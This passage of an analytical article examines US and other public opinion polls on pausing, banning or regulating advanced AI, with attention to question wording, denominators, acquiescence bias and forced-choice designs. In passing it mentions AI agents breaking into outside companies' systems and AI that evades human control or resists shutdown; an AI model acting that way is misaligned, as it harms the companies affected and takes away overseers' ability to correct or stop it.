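| Global ban on data centres big enough to train such AI | 64% |
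| Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| Global ban on developing sentience in AI | 70% |
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | 71% |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71% |
| Global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% |

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a later paper from the project, reports 69% support for the ban on sentient AI.

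These respondents appear willing to ban many things. Support for banning AI smarter than humans was the lowest in the table, below support for banning AI-enhanced humans, a term the survey did not define. The Sentience Institute presumes that people were thinking of futuristic cases rather than AI-powered hearing aids, but acknowledges that this is unclear. The survey also did not define "artificial general intelligence", which the median respondent expected within two years. Some of the 63% may therefore have had a specific danger in mind, while others may have been expressing general unease about new technology.

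Pauketat and her coauthors thought the answers as a whole suggested "supporting slower development without stopping development altogether". This interpretation is reasonable, because a ban on AI smarter than humans would still allow a great deal of other AI.

### Who counts in the percentage

The 63% and the 69% in the table have different denominators. Pauketat and colleagues calculated support for the pause as a share of all respondents, but agreement with the ban as a share of only those who had an opinion, which raises the percentage.

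Excluding people with no opinion raises the reported level of support, and the more people are excluded, the larger the increase. In another survey, reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% said they didn't know. Excluding those who didn't know would raise support to 63/79, or 80%. The 63% support for a ban in the AIMS survey already excludes people with no opinion. If they were also 21% of respondents, supporters made up 0.63 × 0.79, or about 50%, of the whole sample, compared with 63% in the other survey.

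Two other YouGov results on the six-month pause, both listed by AI Impacts, may differ for the same reason. In one, 56% supported the pause and 20% opposed it. In the other, 80% supported it and 19% opposed it, leaving almost nobody undecided. Among people who took a side in the first poll, 74% (56/76) supported the pause. Most of the difference between 56% and 80% could therefore come from the second poll excluding undecided people or not offering an undecided option.

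### People who agree with opposite statements

One pair of AIMS items provides a rare measure of the effect of wording. Respondents saw two opposite statements, and 71% agreed with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" while 37% agreed with "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development".

The level of support implied by the 37% depends on the response scale. Pauketat and colleagues counted "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" as agreement and left out people without an opinion. If the only other answers were three matching degrees of disagreement, 63% disagreed with the second statement, which implies that they supported the regulation. Support would then be 71% with one wording and 63% with the other. If the scale also had a neutral midpoint, some of that 63% were neutral and the implied support is lower.

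With or without a midpoint, the two shares add up to 108%. If the same people answered both items, at least about 8% agreed with both statements, though slightly different people may have had no opinion on each item. A few might have had a consistent view, such as supporting some regulations and opposing others, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is a likelier explanation for most. Agreeing takes less effort than thinking about the statement, and some people find it more polite.

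A simple model can correct for this. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree with everything and the rest answer sincerely, with a share *s* of them supporting the regulation. Then

a + (1 − a) × s = 0.71

a + (1 − a) × (1 − s) = 0.37

Adding the two equations gives 1 + *a* = 1.08, so *a* is 8%. Substituting that into the first equation gives *s* = 0.63/0.92, or about 68%. If some respondents disagreed with everything, the share who agreed with everything must be larger than 8% to produce the same totals.

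The survey's attention check required the answer "Agree", so a respondent who chose "Agree" every time would have passed.

The survey didn't pair the proposed ban with an oppositely worded statement. If the same 8% agreed with the ban automatically, sincere support among people with an opinion was (0.63 − 0.08)/0.92, or about 60%, so automatic agreement alone doesn't explain the majority. But if 21% of the sample also had no opinion, support among all respondents falls to about 47%. The survey is therefore good evidence that most Americans with a view on such a ban favoured it in 2023, but much weaker evidence that most Americans did.

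Some odd combinations of answers have explanations other than acquiescence. When Pauketat and colleagues asked all respondents about the pace of AI development, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% weren't sure. Since 69% of all respondents supported a six-month pause, at least 20% supported it without saying that development was too fast. Someone who isn't sure about the pace can sensibly favour a pause as a precaution, which is a milder view than campaigners usually have in mind when they cite such polls.

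### The autumn 2025 poll

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey gave respondents much more information. They read descriptions of two kinds of AI before answering questions about the benefits and risks of each.

"Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. Examples included running a research project from start to finish, treating patients as well as specialist doctors, carrying out a company's strategy over several years and learning new skills without help. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Examples included making discoveries far beyond human researchers, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI.

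Respondents also read that named companies were trying to build both expert-level and superhuman AI, and that many AI researchers thought going from the first to the second might take only months or weeks. Each description ended with the large benefits supporters expected and the serious risks critics warned of.

The descriptions were fairly balanced, and so were the reactions. For superhuman AI, 67% thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. People who have read such a description understand the question better than AIMS respondents did, but they are also less typical of the public, most of whom have never read one.

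Bryson Gillette then asked about several approaches to developing advanced AI, one at a time. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and about the same share supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause until safety is proven had 64% support. Regulating AI like software ranked third, ahead of the pause, so its support was at least about 64%.

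When two support figures come from the same sample, adding them and subtracting 100 gives the smallest possible overlap. At least 37% of adults (73 + 64 − 100) therefore supported both slow, regulated development and an immediate pause. By the same calculation, at least 37% supported regulating AI both like drugs and like software. These two approaches are very different in practice, because a drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine, while most software companies can release a product whenever they like. People who mainly want someone to be in charge could support either.

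Respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development. Since more than half supported each, some must have supported both. These respondents were a small part of the sample, so the 52% is imprecise, but the overlap suggests that people who support one proposal don't necessarily reject its opposite.

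### Two groups in one 64%

Another question in the survey asked when, if ever, developers should build each kind of AI. This question has an advantage over the separate items because people who agree with everything can't choose every answer.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once someone confirms it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
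| Total "not bought in" | 57% | 64% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The remaining few percent fall outside these groups. Opposition was more common and firmer when the question was about more powerful AI. For expert-level AI, more than twice as many people chose the conditional answer as chose "never", but for superhuman AI the two groups were almost equal in size.

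The 64% in the table is a different result from the 64% who supported an immediate pause. The pause question was about advanced AI in general, not superhuman AI, and respondents said only how much they supported that one proposal. An article that cites "64%" should specify which result.

The Future of Life Institute's summary reports a strong consensus that superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe "(64%), or should never be developed at all". Readers could take this to mean that 64% chose the conditional answer, but only 34% did. The summary also makes scientific agreement the condition for development, whereas Bryson Gillette describes the option only as confirming that the technology can be controlled and made safe.

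Adding the 30% and the 34% together supports the claim that most adults opposed building superhuman AI under the conditions of 2025. The total is misleading as evidence of support for a permanent ban, which 30% favored. An opponent of a ban could equally add the 34% to the 16% who would let companies proceed and report that half of adults were willing to allow superhuman AI. Both totals include the 34%, whose answer depends on whether they think anyone can show that the technology is safe.

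### A pause and a ban in the same question

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Data for Progress, a polling firm, then asked over 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

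Pollsters call a question double-barrelled when it covers two policies but allows only one answer. If the 68% who said yes all liked both the pause and the ban, then each had at least 68% support. If people said yes when they liked either one, both could have minority support. For example, 40% might want only the pause and another 28% only the ban. The question can also understate support for a pause, since some of the 25% who said no may have wanted one but objected to a permanent ban.

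The 2025 survey suggests that the difference between a pause and a permanent ban matters a great deal. The 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it was shown to be safe have reason to support the proposed pause but oppose the permanent ban. Together with the 30% who wanted it never to be built, they make up 64%, close to the 68% that Data for Progress found. The two polls may have measured roughly the same coalition. This is only a guess, because the samples were different and almost a year apart, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that support for a permanent ban had more than doubled.

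Other polls that month found majority support for milder policies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If this poll and the one that found 68% support for the Sanders–Casar proposal accurately described the same population, at least 54% (68 + 86 − 100) supported both policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in its headline that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

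### Faults to check for

Anyone who wants to use a single-proposal result should read the full question and find out who answered it. Four faults are common:

- **Two policies in one item.** Some questions hide the second policy behind the word "or". In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". Someone who wanted slower progress but strongly opposed a stop could honestly agree.

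- **A condition hidden in the wording.** Supporters of a pause "until safety is proven" may have very different standards of proof in mind. A definition can have a similar effect. Common Dreams describes the AI that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban as able to resist human attempts to shut it down, and a voter who would ban that might still accept a superintelligence that people could switch off. It also matters who would build the AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which leaves open how they would feel about a publicly run international project.

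- **Endorsers named in the question.** Respondents who know little about AI may rely on what they think of the people named. The 1,000 technology leaders in YouGov's question probably made a pause sound like the expert view. A politician's name can move support in either direction, depending on the respondent's party.

- **Self-selected reader polls.** In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark invited readers to take a survey that accompanied a book on the future of AI. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, published answers from the first 14,866 people, including whether they wanted superintelligence. The simple formula would give a sample that size a margin of error of just ±0.8 points, but the respondents had come because the subject interested them. Rethink Priorities also relied on volunteers, but they saw only "A survey about current attitudes" before they started, so an interest in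 AI had little influence on who took part.

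## Polls that make people choose between a halt and safeguards

In a forced choice, pollsters describe at least two policies and respondents pick the one they prefer, so someone who would accept either a halt or safeguards can no longer be counted as supporting both. Most of these questions allow "not sure", so the shares for the policies rarely add up to 100%.

These polls can also make people choose between policies that are compatible. A government could ban more powerful systems and regulate the ones already on sale, but a respondent who wants both has to pick one. Someone who chooses safeguards over a ban therefore prefers safeguards, but might still support a ban.

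### Three policies, two at a time

In its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute described three policies. In slightly shortened form, they were:

| Label | What respondents read |
|---|---|
| No regulation | AI systems face no regulatory requirements. Users bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models face no additional rules. |
| Regulatory guardrails | Companies must apply safety measures and security standards to their most advanced models. The models must have guardrails against extreme risks, including use in making bioweapons and evading human control. |
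| Ban | Building AI more powerful than today's is illegal for the time being. Companies may build it only after more research has proved that it would be safe. |

Respondents chose between two of these at a time, which took three questions.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
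| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

Supporters of a ban on more powerful AI could accurately quote only the last row, where 63% of voters favor one, while opponents could just as accurately quote the row above it, where 21% do.

Guardrails beat both a ban and no regulation in head-to-head choices, but a middle option usually wins such comparisons. If people like a policy less the further it is from their favourite, those who most want a ban and those who most want no regulation will both rank guardrails second. Guardrails then lose only if more than half of voters have the same extreme as their first choice. They could in principle win both comparisons even if hardly anyone liked them best.

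That can't be the case here, because at least 44% (66 + 78 − 100) chose guardrails both times, so guardrails were their first choice of the three. At most 21% could have put the ban first, and at most 8% could have put no regulation first.

### Where the ban's supporters went

Support for the ban fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when the alternative was guardrails. At least 42% of voters (63 − 21) therefore chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails. Some of them may not have preferred guardrails either, because 13% of the sample were unsure when choosing between guardrails and the ban. Since 66% chose guardrails, at least 29% (63 + 66 − 100) switched from the ban to guardrails.

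The true figure is probably closer to 42% than to 29%. It would be as low as 29% only if everyone who was unsure whether they preferred guardrails or a ban had firmly picked the ban over no regulation, but people who are unsure about one question are likely to be unsure about the other.

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% support for a ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That is fair for about two thirds of the ban's supporters, who switched to regulation when it was offered. The rest, 21% of voters, chose the ban even then. Those who switched also preferred a ban to doing nothing, and they might well accept one if Congress could agree on nothing else. The relevant percentage for a particular bill depends on what would happen if the bill failed.

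Support for no regulation depended just as much on the alternative. It was chosen by 17% of people over a ban and by 8% over guardrails, so more than half of those who preferred it to a ban did not prefer it to guardrails.

Guardrails themselves lost much less when the competition changed, falling from 78% to 66%. The Institute also asked about government oversight in several other ways:

| Question | For more oversight | Against, or for less |
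|---|---|---|
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review before release or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

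Formal review had 65% support when it was proposed alone, and 68% chose it over light-touch oversight, so making people choose hardly changed the result. But in all four choices in this table, the alternative was laxer than the oversight option. Only one AI policy question in the survey offered a choice between guardrails and something stricter.

Support for the ban also differed by party more than the Institute's report suggests. The report calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest gap in the study at 11 points, on export controls. But in the toplines, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. Given the sample sizes and the design effect calculated earlier, chance could explain a gap of up to about 10 points.

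### A ban on local data centres

Three more questions followed the same pattern for data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI. One policy would keep new data centres out of the respondent's community. Another would allow them and leave AI unregulated. A third would allow them and require guardrails on AI systems, which could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers who need retraining.

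| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or allow without AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |
| Allow with guardrails or ban | 47–38 | 44–44 | 54–29 | 42–41 |
| Allow with guardrails or without AI rules | 73–6 | 72–8 | 76–6 | 71–5 |

Support for the local ban fell 19 points, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included guardrails. That is less than half the drop for the ban on more powerful AI. At least 4% of voters must have switched from the ban to guardrails (57 + 47 − 100), but the rest of the drop could be people who became unsure, since 15% were unsure in the second question. The 9-point lead for guardrails is only just larger than chance could produce. Republicans, who made up 34% of the sample and preferred guardrails by 25 points, accounted for 8.5 points of that lead.

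The publicity was less careful about whether respondents could refuse a data centre. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes "majority support once safety guardrails are attached", yet only 47% chose the regulated data centre when they could refuse it. The 73% in the last row is a majority, but those respondents could not refuse. Similarly, the full report says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a data centre with guardrails, but 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans did so when they could choose a ban instead.

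It is a little surprising that guardrails on AI had any effect on voters' views of data centres. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, attributes the backlash to rising electricity prices, which the guardrails would do nothing about. Some voters may have objected to AI more than to the building, and others may have found a long list of protections reassuring. The September poll covered by that story named no alternative, and 72% of adults in it said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

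### Do not build until controllable

Earlier in the June survey, 82% agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. Another 8% disagreed and 10% were unsure. Support was nearly the same among Democrats (84%), Republicans (83%) and independents (79%).

All 1,007 respondents appear to have answered both this question and the one on which 66% chose guardrails over a ban, so the two results can be combined. The AI Policy Institute lists a restricted group of respondents for only two questions, on 2024 vote and party leaning. However, its account of the method mentions split-sample experiments in connection with the questions on oversight. Even if a random half of the sample had answered each question, each half would represent the same electorate, so the results could still be combined, with a wider margin of error.

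At least 48% of voters (82 + 66 − 100) therefore said both that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it and that they preferred guardrails to a ban on AI more powerful than today's. The share could be as high as 66%. Some of the 82% will have agreed out of habit. If 8% of the sample did so, as estimated earlier for a different survey, the minimum share who held both views falls to 40%.

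Whether those voters want a halt depends on how they understood the statement. Like the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, it would bar companies from building smarter-than-human systems until they had proved their case. But it doesn't define when a system counts as smarter than humans. A respondent who thinks such systems are decades away can agree without expecting any company to change its plans, while someone who expects them next year is asking for an almost immediate stop. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge the companies' case, and companies that could certify themselves might hardly slow down.

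A company may not sell a new drug until trials show that it is safe and works. People call this regulation rather than a ban because the company knows which trials to run. No comparable test exists for whether people can control an AI system that outthinks its testers. Until researchers develop one, a similar rule for AI, honestly enforced, would ban smarter-than-human systems and leave anything below that level unrestricted.

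The two answers are therefore consistent, because a voter can want companies to build the next model under strict rules but stop before they build a system that nobody knows how to control. That halt would come later than the ban in the survey. Campaigners on either side who claim these voters as supporters are leaving out one of the two answers.

### What independent pollsters found in September

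The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, so polls from organizations that don't are a useful check on its results. Three such organizations published relevant polls in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown.

The Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points.

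Claims Journal added the two largest groups together and reported that nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping. It would be equally accurate to report that at least 47% wanted powerful AI to continue more slowly and 30% wanted it to stop. Bryson Gillette's graded question about superhuman AI also found a large middle group that either side can count as supporters.

On a separate question, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. At least 16% of adults (30 + 86 − 100) therefore wanted a stop and supported the standards. That is more than half of the 30% who wanted a stop, so most of them evidently did not see the standards as a rival policy.

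The CBS News finding that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped, published on September 18, points the same way.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% of the more than 2,000 adults in a Politico poll thought AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue because of the potential benefits. Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. The article mentions no option in between, such as continuing more slowly.

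The apparent disagreement between the polls largely disappears once the alternative is taken into account:

| Poll | Strictest option | Alternative | Share for the strictest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban until research proves safety | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September | Pause | Continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, plus two others | 30% |
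| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban until research proves safety | Guardrails | 21% |

About half or more of respondents choose a halt when the only alternative is to continue AI development, but only a fifth to a third do when they can choose a milder restraint instead. The polls differ in many other ways, but the June survey found the same drop among the same people with almost identical wording for the ban, so the alternative offered is the most likely reason for the difference.

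The gap between 21% and 30% is too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. Quinnipiac's option was milder, since evaluating whether a system is safe requires less than proving that it is, and respondents didn't have to endorse making anything illegal. Opinion may also have hardened over the summer.

Some forced-choice polls do not offer a halt as an option. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, found that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The closest option for voters who wanted development to stop was "careful", so the poll does not measure how many of the eight in ten wanted a halt.

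### Whether the wording decides the winner

A sceptic could say that a forced choice measures how attractive the pollster made each option, and that sponsors usually find a majority for the policy they want. The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, paid for a survey and reported that 64% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions. The AI Policy Institute, which wants binding safeguards, found 66% support for guardrails.

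The June wording favours guardrails. It describes them as protections that models would have to include against two frightening dangers, and it doesn't mention delay, expense or possible failure. The ban has an obvious drawback, since companies would have to stop, and its description doesn't name the dangers a ban would prevent. More seriously, the guardrails option assumes that developers know how to prevent a model from evading human control, so a respondent who trusted the description had little reason to choose the ban. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a halt and supporters of safety work is about whether developers can learn to do this in time.

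The AI Policy Institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". In the toplines, the three questions on guardrails, the ban and no regulation include no arguments against any policy, unless the competing option counts as one. Several other questions include critics' arguments, such as red tape and slower innovation.

The order of the questions may have helped too. If respondents saw them in the printed order, they answered six questions about government safety reviews and three about keeping AI under control before the first mention of guardrails. The order of the options within each question probably mattered less. The toplines list the winning option second in all six choices involving guardrails or a ban, and the Institute doesn't say whether it shuffled the options on screen. But people reading a list tend, if anything, to favour the first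 option, which would have helped the losing options.

A fairer description would probably narrow the 66–21 lead for guardrails over the ban without reversing it. To produce a tie, 22.5% of voters would have to switch from guardrails to the ban, or about a third of those who chose guardrails. The differences in the polls discussed earlier were much smaller. Support for a six-month pause was 9 points lower in Rethink Priorities' survey than in YouGov's, even though the sample had changed as well as the wording. Reversing a statement about regulation in the AIMS survey changed the implied support by about 8 points. The 47–38 result on data centres is less secure, since a switch by 4.5% of voters would make it a tie.

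Quinnipiac's result also counts against the sceptic. Quinnipiac has no policy demand to promote, yet more of its respondents chose slowing down than stopping. The AI Policy Institute also published the 63% support for a ban, even though that figure fits poorly with its argument that voters want safeguards instead.

Past results from the same sponsor are less informative than they seem. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races and by 81% to 8% in toss-up House districts. This confirms that having no regulation is unpopular, which was already clear. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* says that 80% of voters preferred mandated safety measures when presented with four approaches, and that 24% preferred a non-restrictive approach. Those figures add up to 104%, so they can't both come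 from a question that allowed only one answer.

The drawbacks a poll names can sway respondents more than its descriptions of the policies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported safety standards even if they slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. But respondents split when Politico asked whether falling behind other countries was an acceptable risk of slowing down, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

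In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of adults put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half (81 + 69 − 100) held both views. People asked about only one of these concerns might answer differently if the question also mentioned the other.

### A fairer question

A fair question would describe every policy in about the same detail and give a benefit and a drawback of each. It would also include a position between continuing under safeguards and stopping now, because the June results suggest that many voters hold such a position. People can still support regulation after hearing about its costs. In a University of Maryland (2025) survey, Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

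One possible version is this:

*Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than any that exist today. Experts disagree about how useful and how dangerous these systems would be. Other countries might not adopt the same policy as the United States. Which policy would you most like the US government to adopt?*

- *No new rules. Companies may build more capable AI without new legal duties. Any benefits would come soonest, but nobody outside the companies would have to check for dangers.*
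- *Required safeguards. Companies may build more capable AI if it passes independent safety tests. Most benefits would still come, but the tests might miss a dangerous system.*
- *Safeguards with a stopping point. The same tests apply, and all companies must stop if any system shows a dangerous ability listed in advance. This might catch a danger early, but it might also come too late.*
- *Pause until safety is shown. Companies must stop building more capable AI until independent experts agree that people can control it. This would prevent harm from new systems meanwhile, but might delay benefits for many years.*
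- *Permanent ban. Companies may never build more capable AI. This would prevent harm from new systems for good, but people would lose any benefits for good too.*
- *Not sure.*

The draft deliberately omits "guardrails" because it sounds reassuring and "outright" because it sounds extreme. The introduction mentions other countries once, so that the risk of falling behind doesn't count against only the stricter policies. Supporters of each policy should still check the draft before anyone uses it. A campaigner for a pause might reasonably object that "many years" is a guess.

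Because the policies range from lax to strict, shuffling them would make the list hard to follow. Half the respondents could see the laxest policy first and the other half the strictest first, with "not sure" always last. The pollster should then ask for a second choice. This would show, for example, how many people whose first choice is a permanent ban would settle for a pause and how many for safeguards.

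A list of five options also encourages people without a firm view to pick one near the middle. To measure this, the pollster could leave out the permanent ban for a random half of the sample, which makes the pause the strictest option. Support for the pause should then rise, because people who would have chosen the ban have to choose something else. If it falls instead, some people were choosing the pause because it looked moderate next to the ban.

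Such experiments need large samples. If a poll interviews 2,000 people, splits them into two equal groups and has a design effect of 1.7, each group has an effective sample size of about 588, and a difference of up to 5.7 points between the groups could be due to chance. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 8,000 interviews.

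## What surveys show about support for safety work itself

In June 2026, two thirds of voters chose guardrails over a ban. The guardrails option described a duty on companies, and nobody asked voters whether they wanted to pay for research into how to meet it. Their choice therefore doesn't show whether the public backs research into controlling AI.

Pollsters use "safety" to mean three things: an outcome that people want, such as AI staying under human control; a duty on companies, such as testing; and the research that would make either possible. People can want the outcome without having thought about the research or its funding.

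Nearly all the evidence concerns outcomes and duties.

### Wanting AI to be safe

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% of respondents said companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control over it. Australians appear just as demanding. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. In the same survey, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

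That last question is worded as if the delay will work. Respondents approved of the delay and its result, but their answers don't show whether they would fund the safety work needed in the meantime.

The longest-running question, whether AI and robots "require careful management", is vaguer still. In June 2018 YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then a research group at Oxford. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report that 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. They randomly varied whether the statement mentioned AI, robots or both, and found no detectable difference in the responses.

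In *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) report asking 4,000 Americans and 9,350 people in ten European countries early in 2023 whether they agreed with the statement about AI. In the United States 91% agreed, as did 92% in Europe. The share of Americans who "totally" agreed had risen from 52% in 2018 to 71%.

It is hard to think of a powerful technology that doesn't require careful management, and Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues concede in a footnote that this kind of question "invites consent". They argue that the increase is still informative because the wording stayed the same. That is fair for the increase in total agreement, but the increase in overall agreement is less impressive. It was about 8 points, while "don't know" answers fell by 6, so much of it could come from people who had no opinion in 2018 and later picked the obvious answer.

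"Careful management" could also mean anything from an ethics committee to a ban. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 survey that asked Americans about both careful management and government regulation. More people supported regulation than opposed it, but far more supported careful management.

### Wanting companies to follow rules

In 2025 Gallup surveyed American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological strength. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and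 79% among both Republicans and independents.

This is better evidence than agreement that AI needs careful management, because both options involved a trade-off. But the wording makes it weaker evidence about safety. Someone who cared only about leaked medical records would have chosen the rules because they covered "data security". The word "maintain" also suggests that the rules already exist, which favours keeping them. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

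In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% (80 + 79 − 100) therefore supported the rules and also thought a US lead was important, so most supporters of the rules probably did not want to halt AI development.

Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before release. Independent experts were the most popular choice at 72%, followed by the government at 48% and the companies themselves at 37%. Respondents could endorse more than one. In a 2023 survey for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, majorities in all nine countries surveyed agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

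Other American polls on safety requirements had similar results. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% of 1,700 registered voters wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. A smaller majority, 57%, wanted more government oversight even if it slowed AI progress.

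A testing rule creates some demand for research, since testers need methods. But a test can only reveal that a model is dangerous, not make it safe, and a voter may reasonably expect the company to make it safe at its own expense.

### Questions that mention research or money

The 2023 AIMS survey did not ask about support for AI safety research. Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI safety was "one of the most important issues in the world today", and respondents generally agreed. They also asked whether people would consider donating to an organisation that works to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Respondents could say yes without giving any money, and the organisation could be a research laboratory or a campaign for a ban. One statement in the survey was about asking governments and companies to fund research, but that research was meant to protect robots and AIs.

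The closest American questions come from the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), an online poll of 1,228 people in January 2025. Respondents considered two proposals about the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to advance the science of AI safety, evaluate models and write voluntary standards. A third proposal was about its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

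| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies meet cybersecurity standards | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| Authorise the AI Safety Institute in law, so that it outlasts any one administration | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Do the same, and add government test facilities, prizes for AI breakthroughs, research datasets and international collaboration | 47% | 16% | 38% |
| Create a foundation that accepts private money to support NIST | 43% | 18% | 39% |

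The table includes the cybersecurity item, a duty on companies, for comparison. Support for it was 12 to 25 points higher than support for the institutions, mostly because fewer people were unsure. Among respondents with an opinion, 88% supported the cybersecurity standards (68/77), 82% the simple authorisation (56/68) and 70% the foundation (43/61). People don't seem hostile to public bodies that do technical work, but many have no view on them.

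Support fell from 56% for the simple authorisation to 47% for the larger bill, which added research, but the description of the institute also changed. For the simple authorisation, respondents first read that the institute aimed to protect national security, public safety and individual rights. For the larger bill, they read only that it creates voluntary standards. The missing explanation, rather than the added research, could account for some or all of the drop.

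None of these proposals includes public money for safety research. Authorising an institute doesn't set its budget, the prizes were for AI breakthroughs in general, and the foundation would have raised money from companies and philanthropists because NIST was short of federal funds.

Polls from other countries have the same gap. In October 2023, according to Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 62% of British adults and 52% of Americans supported an international, government-backed institute whose only stated job was to test whether powerful AI is safe. Australia announced a national institute in late 2025. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (Safe AI Campaign, 2026) found that only 9% of 2,010 Australians had heard of it or of the national AI plan in January 2026. After reading a sentence about the institute's purpose, which included building technical expertise on new risks, 57% expected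 it to be effective. But only 12% expected it to be "very effective", and people can expect an institute to work without wanting to pay for it.

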